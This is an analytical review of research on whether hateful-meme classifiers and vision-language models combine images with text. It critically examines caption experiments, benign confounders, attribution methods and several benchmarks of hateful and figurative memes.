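The same retraining produced the 0.02 drop in average macro-F1 that Aggarwal and colleagues report for adding captions. They tested only the combination of RoBERTa and ResNet, using captions from BLIP, a model that describes pictures. On test memes without captions, the average fell by 0.026 over the nine pairs of training and test sets. More than half of that drop came from the pair that used Hateful Memes for both training and testing, where the score fell from 0.62 to 0.49. The six cross-domain scores hardly changed, falling by 0.003 on average.

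In another part of the same experiment, adding captions to the test memes raised the cross-domain scores of classifiers trained on HarMeme by 0.09 on average, more than four times the drop.

Blaier, Malkiel and Wolf (2021), in *Caption Enriched Samples for Improving Hateful Memes Detection*, had already run a similar experiment on Hateful Memes and got the opposite result. All four of their models improved when they added captions during training:

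| Model | Sees the picture | AUROC without captions | AUROC with captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 0.651 | 0.707 |
| RoBERTa | No | 0.658 | 0.724 |
| ViLBERT | Yes | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| VisualBERT | Yes | 0.714 | 0.729 |

This fits poorly with the 2024 interpretation. If captions draw a classifier's attention to low-level matches between words and objects, they should most hurt the models that can make such matches. VisualBERT and ViLBERT can, because they compare words with regions of the picture, but both improved with captions.

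One comparison in the table does fit the claim about concrete alignment. RoBERTa with captions, which receives a plain description of at most 15 words instead of the picture, did slightly better than VisualBERT without captions, which receives the picture itself. One would expect this if VisualBERT took little more from the picture than the names of the objects in it, but a model that read pictures badly would give the same result.

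Caption quality matters too. In one meme shown by Blaier and colleagues, the captioning program described a shoe coming out of the sea as a dog with a frisbee. VisualBERT correctly labelled the meme hateful without the caption but not with it. Mistakes like this may have caused some of the harm that Aggarwal and colleagues measured.

Their last experiment used benign confounders, which are harmless versions of hateful memes. The team made them from 100 hateful memes by changing either the text, with a program that rewrites sentences, or the picture, by replacing one famous person with another, such as Anne Frank with Adolf Hitler. The RoBERTa and ResNet combination scored 0.18 higher on average when the text had changed than when the picture had. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that the model responds to changes in the text but not in the picture.

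Kiela and colleagues define the benign confounders in Hateful Memes as memes whose label flips to harmless, but they are mistakenly described here as carrying the label "hateful". If that were true, 90% of the original test set would be hateful instead of half. The paper's own table lists 37.56% of the whole dataset as hateful, which agrees with the original labels, so the mistake is probably only in the wording.

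The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the 100 memes were chosen. The introduction describes memes from HarMeme and Hateful Memes that feature celebrities or known figures. The methods section mentions only Hateful Memes and says the team excluded memes with such figures. That can't be right, because the next step was to replace the famous person, and an appendix lists the people involved.

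Using famous faces limits what the experiment can show. ResNet is a network for recognising kinds of object, so it may not distinguish one person's portrait from another's. A classifier that can't tell the faces apart would fail this test even if it were good at metaphor.

In one variant, the team added a caption and the celebrity's name to the text. Scores on the picture-swapped memes rose by only 0.03 on average. This suggests that failing to recognise the face was not the whole problem, and that the classifier had not learned what difference the person makes.

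Some of the scores are also suspiciously low. One classifier, trained on MAMI with captions, got a macro-F1 of 0.10 on the picture-swapped memes, which is possible only if it mislabelled nearly nine in ten. If the set had paired each hateful original with its harmless copy, a classifier that ignored the picture would have got half of them right. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report the mix of labels in the two sets, so a difference in that mix may explain part of the 0.18 gap.

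### The step to "a concrete level"

The caption, Shapley and confounder experiments all used the combination of RoBERTa and ResNet. This model summarizes the text and the image separately before joining them, so it can't match the word "skunk" to the part of the picture that shows a skunk. VisualBERT and UNITER can, but the team used them only in the cross-domain tests. The team says it limited the later analyses to one classifier for efficiency.

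Aggarwal and colleagues say that text classifiers align text and image at an abstract, metaphorical level, but a text classifier does not take the image as input. At most, its input includes a caption, which usually describes the image literally.

None of the experiments separated metaphorical memes from literal ones either. To support the claim that models miss figurative meaning, a classifier would have to do well on memes that require only object recognition and badly on equally difficult memes that require understanding a comparison.

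### Studies in which the picture counts for more

Two other studies of hateful-meme classifiers found that the picture mattered more than the text. In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) measured gradients, which show how much a model's output would change if an input feature changed very slightly. They added up the gradients for the text and for the picture in 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. The averages were 3.0 for text and 7.7 for the picture in VisualBERT, and 3.2 and 4.1 in ViLBERT.

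The classifiers always received 100 regions of the picture but only about 14 words on average. Hee and colleagues suggest that the models may favour the input with more features. The image totals would also be larger because they sum more terms. Dividing VisualBERT's totals by the number of features gives roughly 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, which reverses the ranking.

Guo and colleagues also used gradients, on the 1,340 hateful memes in their Covid-19 set. The gradient total for the picture was 1.7 to 1.9 times the total for the text in two versions of VisualBERT, and about nine times in MMBT. They then blanked out one input at a time. MMBT's F1 was 0.21 without the picture and 0 without the text. Both VisualBERT models also did better with only the text than with only the picture, although all these scores were very low. So the two methods gave opposite results for the same models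 and memes.

Gradient scores and deletion scores can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose that one word makes a classifier 99% sure that a meme is hateful. A tiny change to the word barely affects the output, so its gradient is small, but deleting the word might bring the output down to 10%. Hasić and colleagues point out that such scores also depend on the reference input, which is what replaces the original. If a meme shows a skunk, replacing the picture with a black rectangle measures what the picture adds to the text, while replacing it with a picture of roses measures what the skunk adds compared with a flower.

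Parcalabescu and Frank describe an earlier disagreement of this kind in general research on vision-language models. One team replaced pictures or captions with others and found that text mattered more, while another deleted parts of the input and found that the picture mattered more. Both measured accuracy or prediction performance, which can miss an input that the model used but that led to a wrong prediction. When Parcalabescu and Frank applied their own measure to six models, CLIP relied about equally on both inputs, LXMERT relied more on the picture, and the versions of ALBEF relied more on the text.

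A meme's text is hard to separate from its picture because the words are printed on the picture. In the original tests on Hateful Memes by Kiela and colleagues, a text-only BERT had an AUROC of 0.69, and the better of two picture-only models had 0.58. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* reports the reverse with CLIP, 0.63 for the text alone and 0.80 for the picture alone, and suggests this is likely because CLIP can read the printed words.

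Dataset shortcuts can favour the image too. Jennifer and colleagues concluded that images are more informative than text after a VisualBERT ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.85 on memes with text and 0.81 when its hateful training memes had no text. But all the hateful training memes came from 4chan and all the harmless ones from Facebook's dataset, so the ensemble could have learned to tell the two sources apart rather than to recognise hate.

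Hee and colleagues also looked at which parts of the picture VisualBERT's attention linked to particular words. Sexist memes sometimes use the name of a kitchen appliance to mean women. In one such meme, several attention heads linked the word to the regions showing a woman. This suggests that such models don't only connect words with the objects they name, but the evidence is weak because Hee and colleagues chose the heads that showed the pattern best.

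The connection also led VisualBERT to label a harmless meme hateful when it contained the same word and a picture of a woman. The model seems to have learned that the two often occur together in hateful memes, without interpreting the particular meme. In another harmless meme, the word "Islamic" appeared to trigger the label, with little connection to any part of the picture. That error looks like a bias towards the hateful label when a group is named.

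### Generative models

A more recent comparison suggests that current models do gain from having both inputs. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.53 on Hateful Memes for the best single-input classifier, and 0.80 for a generative model that reasons about the picture and the text together. The models also differ in size and training, so the second input can't explain the whole gap. Still, a model that relied only on text could hardly reach 0.80 on a dataset with so many benign confounders.

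Attribution studies of generative models have mostly used ordinary photographs. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) measured how much four 7-billion-parameter models relied on each input. Text accounted for 85% to 97% of the attribution when the models answered questions about photos, and 1 to 30 percentage points less when they explained their answers.

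These numbers don't carry over directly to memes, because "text" here includes the question and instructions, while a meme's own words often reach the model as part of the picture. The difference between answers and explanations is more relevant. A model could choose a label mainly from the text and then describe the picture in detail to justify it. So when researchers read a model's justification to find out why it missed a meme, the reasoning they read may have had little effect on the decision.

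In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise measures that ignore the signs of Shapley values and propose one that keeps them. Their measure takes the answer a model gives without the picture and calculates how strongly each part of the full input pulls the model towards or away from that answer. For example, a model that says "yellow" when shown a banana of another colour is following what it has learned from text.

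They tested nine generative models on questions designed so that the picture conflicts with such expectations, and sorted the results into ten equal groups by this score. Accuracy was 96% in the group with the weakest pull towards the text-only answer and 15% in the group with the strongest. They did not test memes, but the skunk meme also requires a model to give the picture more weight than the text. The measure could show whether models do this with memes, but it would not explain their failures.

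The share of credit given to each input also reveals little about which detail decided the label. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) gives the example of a meme with the words "shoot them" that is harmless because the boys in the picture are holding video game controllers. A classifier has to recognise a small object, the controller, and connect it with "shoot". Without this concrete matching, it would mistake a joke about a game for a threat.

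## Tests with matched hateful and harmless memes

A more direct test of whether a model connects a meme's picture with its text is to change one and keep the other. If roses replace the skunk and the text stays the same, a model that still calls the meme an insult was not using the picture. Researchers have tested models on memes built this way since 2020.

### How the Hateful Memes Challenge built its pairs

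Facebook AI released the Hateful Memes dataset in May 2020, along with a competition that had a $100,000 prize pool (Meta AI, 2020). Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. They removed duplicates and images that weren't memes, which left 162,000. Annotators then dropped memes that were not in English or that showed prohibited material such as nudity or calls to violence. They also dropped memes containing slurs, because a slur makes the text hateful whatever the picture shows. About 46,000 memes remained.

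To avoid licensing problems, the annotators rebuilt each meme by placing its text over a Getty Images stock photograph that kept the original meaning. If they found no such photograph, they discarded the meme. Other annotators rated how hateful the new memes were. For the hateful ones, the team looked for the smallest change to the picture or the text that would make the meme harmless. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each of the 10,000 memes in the final dataset.

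These rules probably removed many coded memes. No stock photo can replace a cartoon character that a hate group has adopted as its symbol, so the annotators would have had to discard a meme that depended on one. The dataset can test whether a model combines picture and text, but it is a weak test of whether the model knows a group's codes.

In 40% of the test memes, the picture and text are hateful only in combination, and in another 10% the text or the picture is hateful by itself. The other half consists of memes made harmless by changing the text (20%) or the picture (20%), and ordinary harmless memes (10%).

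This mix limits the accuracy of a model that ignores either the text or the picture. Suppose a classifier reads only the text, but reads it perfectly. A harmless meme with a changed picture has the same text as its hateful original, so the classifier must give both the same answer and get one wrong. If each of these harmless memes has its own original in the test set, the classifier's accuracy can't exceed 80%. The same limit applies to a classifier that sees only the picture.

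Non-experts trained on the definition of hate speech labelled 84.7% of the test memes correctly. In 2020, a text-only BERT labelled 62.8% correctly, and the better of two picture-only models 52.7%. The best model, a VisualBERT pretrained on captioned photographs, reached 69.5%, with an AUROC of 0.75.

The pairs also contain a possible shortcut. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020), the annotators made most of the hateful memes harmless by replacing the text with a description of the picture. A model could therefore learn that a meme is usually harmless when its text describes the picture, and label these memes correctly by literal matching, without understanding the insult in the original. The shortcut doesn't work for memes made harmless by changing the picture, since "love the way you smell today" doesn't describe a bunch of roses either.

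### Scores on Hateful Memes since 2020

The competition's organisers added harmless memes chosen because VisualBERT mislabelled them. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports 140 of these in the new validation set alone. The competition's sets therefore put models similar to VisualBERT at a disadvantage, and scores on them are not comparable with scores on the original test set. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) describes the entry that came third among 3,173 participants. According to Meta's account of the competition, the winners used external knowledge, including labels from software that detects objects in pictures.

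Generative models have since come close to human performance, but only after training on the dataset. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the best recent result in *Learn Before You Judge* by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first on background knowledge about the memes and then on their labels.

| Model | Trained on Hateful Memes | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
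| VisualBERT (2020) | Yes | 69.5% | Kiela and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 63.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes, labels only | 75.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes, knowledge and labels | 83.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 70.2% | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 74.2% | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| People | | 84.7% | Kiela and colleagues |

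A model that uses only the picture or only the text can score at most roughly 80%, so the model that scored 83.5% is very likely combining the two. However, accuracy is calculated over individual memes. In a set of only pairs, a model with 83.5% accuracy could have labelled both memes correctly in as few as 67% of the pairs. Kiela and colleagues designed the test on the idea that a model must reason about both picture and text to label a meme and its altered versions correctly, so the share of pairs with both labels correct would be more informative than the average.

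Training on this dataset also seems to matter more than size. Xu and colleagues list a prompting method that uses a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and reaches 75.8%, well below their 7-billion-parameter model. A trained model may have learned how to interpret memes, or it may have learned patterns specific to this dataset, including the shortcut with literal descriptions. Testing it on different memes can help show which.

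### Ten target groups and 25 devices

Bhaskar and colleagues built FBHM, published in May 2026, for this purpose. They adapted the method from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. Their "functions" are 25 rhetorical devices in five families: visual formats, disguised wording, composition and visual metaphor, sarcasm and other mismatches between tone and intent, and harmless memes that resemble hateful ones. The last family includes counter-speech, meaning replies that criticise or mock hate.

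Four researchers chose 500 base memes from about 800 candidates. They made ten versions of each, changing only the group it refers to, which gave 5,000 memes. The groups are Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. Two experts labelled the base memes independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team set aside 500 memes for its own steering method and tested models on the other 4,500, of which 3,000 are hateful.

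FBHM matches memes differently from Hateful Memes. The ten versions of a base meme seem to share a label, since all the label counts are multiples of ten. Comparing them shows whether a model treats one group differently from another when the device stays the same. A hateful meme in FBHM has no harmless counterpart that differs only in the picture or the text, so an error can't be traced to one input, as it can with the skunk and roses memes.

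The researchers first tested whether skill on the older dataset, Hateful Memes, carried over to FBHM. After fine-tuning on Hateful Memes, Qwen3-VL-8B had a macro-F1 of 0.74 on that dataset and 0.46 on FBHM. Without fine-tuning, it scored 0.68 and 0.46. GPT-5-mini, also without fine-tuning, fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Bhaskar and colleagues take the drop as proof that models exploit the peculiarities of a dataset instead of reasoning about memes. Qwen's score on FBHM was the same with and without fine-tuning, so the training taught it nothing that helped there, but most of the drop can't come from habits it picked up during fine-tuning.

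### What the FBHM scores imply

Two thirds of the test memes are hateful, so always answering "hateful" gives an accuracy of 66.7% and a macro-F1 of 0.40. Pixtral-12B, an open model from Mistral, scored about the same, with 65.4% and 0.42.

Because the test contains 3,000 hateful and 1,500 harmless memes, accuracy and macro-F1 together determine how many of each a model flagged, provided it always gave one of the two answers. Pixtral's scores correspond to flagging about 2,908 of the hateful memes and 1,466 of the harmless ones. The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to the other models.

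| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hateful" | 66.7% | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Pixtral-12B | 65.4% | 0.42 | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 0.46 | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 54.8% | 0.46 | 72% | 80% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.7% | 0.47 | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.6% | 0.52 | 65% | 60% |
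| GPT-5-mini | 58.4% | 0.50 | 74% | 73% |

Pixtral labelled nearly every meme hateful. That bias is enough to explain its score, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the model understood the memes.

Qwen's result is stranger because it flagged harmless memes more often than hateful ones. Its accuracy was about 12 points lower than if it had always given the same answer. Something in the harmless memes seems to have prompted the "hateful" label, since a general bias towards that label would have affected both kinds of meme equally. This is plausible because the researchers designed many of the harmless memes to look like hate. GPT-5-mini flagged both kinds at nearly the same rate, so its answers gave almost no information about the true label.

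Most of the errors were false alarms. GPT-5-mini flagged about 1,100 harmless memes and missed about 780 hateful ones, although the test has twice as many hateful memes as harmless ones. FBHM therefore supports the idea that models misjudge what memes mean, but the typical mistake was to flag a harmless meme, whereas the 2024 claim is about models failing to recognise hateful meaning.

### Which devices cause errors

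Bhaskar and colleagues grouped the misclassified memes by the similarity of their CLIP vectors to find patterns. They compared errors by GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model given 32 labelled examples in its prompt.

The hateful memes that models missed often disguised their wording, reversed their apparent message or expressed contempt as sympathy. Missing the last two is a failure to understand figurative meaning, because the reader has to see past a friendly surface. Disguised wording is closer to a code or a reading problem. Visual metaphor was also difficult. The Qwen model trained on Hateful Memes got 53% right on the family that covers composition and metaphor, even with the 32 examples.

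Harmless text in an irregular font or mixed upper and lower case caused the most false alarms. The researchers suggest that the odd lettering garbles the friendly part of the message while the group's name stays readable. If so, these false alarms began with errors in reading the text, before the models interpreted the meme.

Counter-speech and ironic praise also triggered the hateful label, presumably because hostile words appeared near the name of a group. With 32 examples, the Qwen models got only 24% to 36% of the harmless contrast memes right. A moderation system with the same fault would remove posts by people objecting to hate. The cause is uncertain. A model might react to the group's name alone, or it might follow the sentence but miss whom it criticises. A version of each meme about an unprotected group, such as the fans of a football club, would help to separate these explanations,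 but all ten versions name a protected group.

The clusters are also small. The largest false-alarm cluster for Qwen contained 44 memes, which could come from only about five base memes, since each base meme appears in ten versions. The 4,500 test memes therefore amount to 450 independent ones, an average of about 18 per device.

Bhaskar and colleagues also examined 200 answers from a Qwen model they had improved with steering vectors. One researcher checked the labels and agreed with 188 of them. The team then covered small regions of each meme and recorded whether the answer changed, a method that Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models*. For 27 of the 50 missed hateful memes, covering part of the text corrected the answer, and so did covering part of the picture. For 42 of the 50 hateful memes the model had caught,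 covering a single region never changed the answer.

The team concludes that the model combined picture and text in the memes it missed, but misinterpreted them because they seemed friendly on the surface. However, a model that was nearly undecided would also change its answer after small edits to a meme, whatever it had understood.

### When picture and text change each other's meaning

Neither dataset records whether the picture or the text would be hateful alone. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, gave each item separate labels for the text, the picture and the combination. Their benchmark, H-VLI, has 5,569 items, each pairing a picture with a social media post.

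The three yes-or-no labels can combine in eight ways, which the team sorted into three levels. In *easy* items, the post is hateful if at least one part is, and harmless if neither is. In *normal* items, one part is hateful but the whole is harmless, as when someone posts a bigoted picture to condemn it. In *hard* items, either both parts are harmless but the combination is hateful, as in a hateful version of the skunk meme, or both parts look hateful but the combination isn't.

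These levels allow a simple test of whether a model combines the text and the picture. A hypothetical program could judge each separately, without error, and call a post hateful if either one is. By definition, it would get every easy item right and every other item wrong. The table compares its accuracy with that of the models when Sun and colleagues asked them whether a post was hateful.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
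|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that judges the parts separately | 100% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 39.5% | 61.5% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.9% | 31.8% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | 93.6% | 50.7% | 24.8% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 61.3% | 78.1% | 81.9% |

GPT-5-mini behaved most like the program. Roughly 60% of the hard items are hateful, so always answering "hateful" or always answering "harmless" would have scored much more than 12.4% on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly combined image and text. Judging by its overall figures, it missed about 32 of the 462 hateful posts in the test. Even if all of these were among the hundred or so posts that are hateful only in combination, it would still have recognised about two thirds of them. It made many more mistakes on harmless posts, flagging about 180 of 716.

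The team also asked the models to name the kind of hate, with "not hate" as one of six options. This should be harder than the yes-or-no question, because anyone who answers it correctly has also answered the yes-or-no question. Yet GPT-5-mini got 49.1% of the hard items right with six options and 12.4% with two. GPT-5 got 69.2% with six and 24.8% with two, but the scores leave out the roughly 22% of items it refused to answer, so part of the difference may come from which items it answered. GPT-5-mini refused none, so it must have recognised something in many of these posts that it did not report when asked only whether they were hateful. A low score on the yes-or-no question can therefore come from how the prompt leads a model to separate hateful posts from harmless ones, even when the model has understood the post.

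Other errors look more like missed meaning. One post complained about weeds among white roses, next to a cheerful photograph of people. GPT-4o treated this as a remark about flowers and missed the racist metaphor. It also read a sexist joke that uses the name of a kitchen appliance as slang for women as a complaint about the appliance. Sun and colleagues attribute the second error to missing knowledge.

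The hard items are partly artificial. To make the hateful ones, the researchers collected stereotypes and metaphors about each group, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rephrase them, and paired them at random with pictures associated with that group. A model could do well on such items by flagging any odd remark next to a picture of a minority. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without extra help, may also have had an advantage on sentences it wrote itself. The researchers kept only items where the annotators' majority label matched the intended one. This raised agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) from 0.59 to 0.94 but removed many of the ambiguous posts that make moderation difficult.

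### Scores for newer models

Most published results on matched memes are for small models. The open models in the FBHM study have 8 to 12 billion parameters, and its two OpenAI models are the small versions in their families. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models on H-VLI, came out in 2025.

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* reports results for newer models on 354 memes from HarMeme. Without special training, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 78.8% correctly, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%. A small classifier built on CLIP and trained on HarMeme got 88.0%. These memes have no matched versions, and most are harmless, so a model could score well above 50% by never flagging anything. The figures therefore can't show whether the models combine picture and text. There seem to be no published scores on matched memes for these four models or their successors.

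The same study introduced MemeCF, a collection of memes in which a small detail decides the label. In its hate portion, 272 of the 493 test memes are hateful, so always answering "hateful" gives an F1 of 0.71. A CLIP classifier that saw only the text reached 0.71, and one that saw only the picture reached 0.70. The best trained classifier was 71.4% accurate, barely more than the 70.4% of Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model not trained on the task. On the portion about harm, the trained classifier led Gemma 3 by 24 points. Training on labelled memes seems to help much less when a small detail separates hate from a harmless joke.

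## Tests of figurative meaning

A model's label for a hateful meme doesn't reliably show whether it understood the meme. Several teams have therefore tested whether models can recognise and explain metaphor and irony in memes, without asking them to detect hate. Most of the memes in these tests are harmless, so a model could do well on them and still moderate hateful memes poorly.

### Two early benchmarks

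Hwang and Shwartz (2023), in *MEMECAP*, collected 6,384 memes from Reddit and left out those that workers found offensive. One group of workers saw each picture without its printed text and described it literally. A second group noted which things in the picture stood for something else and briefly summarized what the poster meant. In one meme, the cartoon cat Tom shakes hands with two small cats. Tom stands for the poster, and the small cats stand for the poster's only two followers, one of which is the poster's own second account.

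Three models then wrote such summaries. Students rated the summaries for 30 memes, and the models scored 36.6 points lower than people on whether the summary conveyed the poster's meaning. Hwang and Shwartz concluded that models tend to treat visual elements too literally, which anticipates the 2024 claim. However, they list this as one of several errors, along with copying the printed text and inventing details, and don't report how often each occurred.

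One of the three models, LLaMA, can't process images, so it received the literal description and the printed text. OpenFlamingo, which is built on LLaMA, received the same text plus the picture. The two did about equally well on automatic comparisons with the human summaries. These early models seem to have got little from the picture beyond what a one-sentence description gave them, much as Blaier and colleagues had found with classifiers.

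The second benchmark is closer to hateful material. *FigMemes* (Liu, Geigle and colleagues, 2022) contains 5,141 political memes from 4chan, labelled for the six types of figurative meaning that Zhou and colleagues later used. The paper's best classifier used only the picture, through CLIP's image network, and had an average F1 of 0.48 over the six types. The best classifier using both picture and text got 0.47, and the best using text alone got 0.34. Always answering "yes" to every type would average about 0.27 on the test set, so the classifiers had learned something.

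The models learned partly from layout. Most of the training memes labelled "contrast" have two panels side by side, and in nine of the ten contrast errors the team examined, the classifier had probably relied on the panels and ignored the content. Of the 60 errors examined across all six types, the team attributed nearly 60% to missing outside knowledge or a failure to combine picture, text and context.

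### Figurative meaning where there is none

Generative models can attempt this task without training on labelled memes. Zhou and colleagues tested eight open models from three families: Aya-Vision (8 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion) and Qwen2.5-VL (7, 32 and 72 billion). They defined one type of figurative meaning in the prompt, asked whether the input contained it, and asked for an explanation. They left the word "meme" out of the prompt to avoid swaying the answer.

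The memes came from FigMemes, Memotion 2 and MET-Meme. Memotion 2 supplied 1,500 memes labelled for sarcasm, and MET-Meme supplied 1,054 English memes with a metaphor and the same number without one.

The models said "yes" too often on this kind of test, whereas a model that only matched words to objects should say "no" too often. FigMemes has 495 test memes with no figurative label. When asked about all six types at once, the largest model of each family labeled very few of these memes as non-figurative and assigned one to three types to most of them.

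Qwen-72B found 82% of the 1,438 correct labels in the test set, but only 28% of the labels it assigned were correct. These published figures imply that it assigned about 4,200 labels to 1,542 memes, or 2.7 per meme, compared with the annotators' 0.93. The same calculation gives 3.2 per meme for the largest Aya model and 3.3 for the largest Gemma model. Qwen assigned about 1.8 labels per meme when given only the picture and about 1.5 when given only the text. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models react to the format itself, a picture with words printed on it.

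This bias inflates F1 scores. The table compares the models with a program that always answers "yes" when asked about a single type. In the FigMemes rows, the negative examples are the 495 memes with no figurative label.

| Test | Always "yes": F1 | Eight models: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm (Memotion 2) | 0.63 | 0.63 to 0.64 |
| Metaphor (MET-Meme) | 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Metaphor (FigMemes) | 0.54 | 0.09 to 0.64 |
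| Irony (FigMemes) | 0.56 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| Exaggeration (FigMemes) | 0.52 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Allusion (FigMemes) | 0.52 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Anthropomorphism (FigMemes) | 0.35 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| Contrast (FigMemes) | 0.41 | 0.57 to 0.78 |

On sarcasm, all eight models scored within about 0.01 of the F1 they would get by always answering "yes". This doesn't prove that they did so, because different mixtures of right and wrong answers can produce the same F1, but it's hard to see why else models with 4 to 72 billion parameters would score so alike. The metaphor scores on MET-Meme are only slightly better, although the three Qwen models reached 0.72 to 0.74 when the team asked for a rating between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

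The models beat the constant-answer baseline most clearly on contrast and anthropomorphism. These are often visible in the picture, as two panels or an animal behaving like a person, so a model can spot them without working out what the meme means.

The smallest Qwen model is an exception to the general bias. Its F1 on metaphor in FigMemes was 0.09, so it found at most 37 of the 286 metaphorical memes. Yet it had the best score of all eight models on metaphor in MET-Meme. A model's bias can evidently reverse from one dataset to another, even on the same question.

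Zhou and colleagues report much higher FigMemes scores than the best ones from 2022, but Liu and colleagues also counted memes with other figurative types as negatives, which makes a high F1 harder to get. On the test with all six types at once, which uses the same memes as in 2022, Qwen-72B had an F1 of 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the trained classifier from 2022.

### Removing the picture or the text

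Zhou and colleagues also ran each test with either the text or the picture removed. They removed the text with software that erases the words and fills in the background. To remove the picture, they gave the model only the words.

The models relied on the text to detect irony. Removing the text lowered F1 on irony by between 0.17 and 0.56 for all eight models, while removing the picture changed it by about 0.05 or less for six of them. The body of the paper says irony depends more on the picture, but its results table and conclusion both indicate the opposite. To detect anthropomorphism, the models relied on the picture. They scored between 0.02 and 0.18 from the words alone, and about as well from the picture alone as from the whole meme.

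The bias towards "yes" also makes the irony results hard to interpret. A program that always says "yes" scores 0.56 on irony, and most of the models scored about that or slightly more from the words alone, so they may have called nearly any text ironic. The scores therefore don't establish that the models judge irony by the words and ignore how the words clash with the picture, which is what makes the skunk meme ironic. When the models saw only a picture, they said "no" more often, which is reasonable, since a photograph of a cat, for example, isn't ironic without a caption.

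The metaphor results have the same problem. Removing either half lowered every model's F1 on MET-Meme, and the team infers that recognising metaphor takes both. For Qwen-72B, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.51 without the text and to 0.56 without the picture. Now consider a program that picks a share q of the memes at random and answers "yes" to those. On a balanced set its F1 is

F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

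which is 0.67 if it always says "yes" and 0.50 if it says "yes" half the time. A drop like Qwen's could therefore come from a model that says "yes" less often when half of the meme is missing, whether or not it ever connected the two halves. A test of that connection would have to keep both halves and change one of them, as the benign confounders do.

### Correct labels with wrong explanations

A model's explanation gives a better idea of how it interpreted a meme. Zhou and colleagues sampled 90 memes, 30 from each collection, and two people rated each model's explanations on seven criteria, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The two raters' scores agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.79).

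Raters gave the highest scores for covering the important parts of the text and lower ones for covering the picture. Most models did worst on correctness, which measured whether the explanation conveyed what the poster intended. Three of the eight averaged below 2, the middle of the scale. The models also ranked differently on these ratings than on F1. Qwen-72B had the best average F1, but its explanations were rated no better than those of the 32-billion-parameter version, except that it invented less.

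According to Zhou and colleagues, the explanations that didn't fit the meme mostly came from misreading the picture, though they describe these errors without counting them. One meme shows a finger lifting a cat's nose, opening its mouth as if to say "A". Aya-32B mistook the finger for a hushing gesture and explained the picture as a metaphor for silence. In another meme, water spilling away before it reaches a glass stands for failing to take in information. All eight models correctly labelled this meme metaphorical, but they overlooked the spill and explained it as showing how people absorb information.

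In both cases the model looked for a figurative meaning but based it on a misreading of the picture. Literal matching is a different fault and would have produced a plain description of a cat or a glass. Better recognition of objects and their positions would probably have helped.

Some errors did not begin with the picture. Half of the models missed the point of a meme that mocks people who pay $1,000 for a phone and then resent paying 99 cents for an app. Understanding it depends on knowing how people behave. In a third kind of error, the models' bias towards answering "yes" spoiled their explanations. Qwen-72B labelled a motivational meme with no sarcasm as sarcastic, then wrote that it contained no sarcasm. Gemma-12B also called it sarcastic, arguing that the determined face of the baby in the picture contrasted with how chaotic planning usually is.

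Models can show the same faults even when they label hateful memes correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a racist meme about Black children that GPT-4o mini correctly called hateful. Its justification cited a neutral stock phrase about white people as objectionable and left out the words that conveyed the attack. In their other example, LLaVA-7B's justification for a misogynistic meme included an invented phrase. Two examples can't show how common this is, and the team probably didn't check the correct answers systematically, since it describes its manual review as covering misclassified memes. Even with a correct label, a moderator who relied on such a justification would be misled about why the meme broke the rules.

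### How far models trail people

Most of these tests don't show how well a person would do. *MemeQA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave people and models the same questions, and its results also help show where the models fail. For each of 950 Facebook memes on social and political topics, annotators wrote out how they got from the picture and words to the meaning. The team turned these accounts into 9,031 multiple-choice questions about separate steps of the reasoning.

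GPT-4o, the best of the six models without extra training, averaged 59.6%, compared with 81.9% for people and 10.9% for random guessing. The gap varied widely by question type.

| What the question asks for | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Important things in the picture | 73.6% | 93.1% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Conclusions along the way | 58.3% | 77.8% |
| What the meme does to its target (such as criticise) | 59.1% | 92.0% |
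| What the author meant overall | 59.6% | 97.9% |

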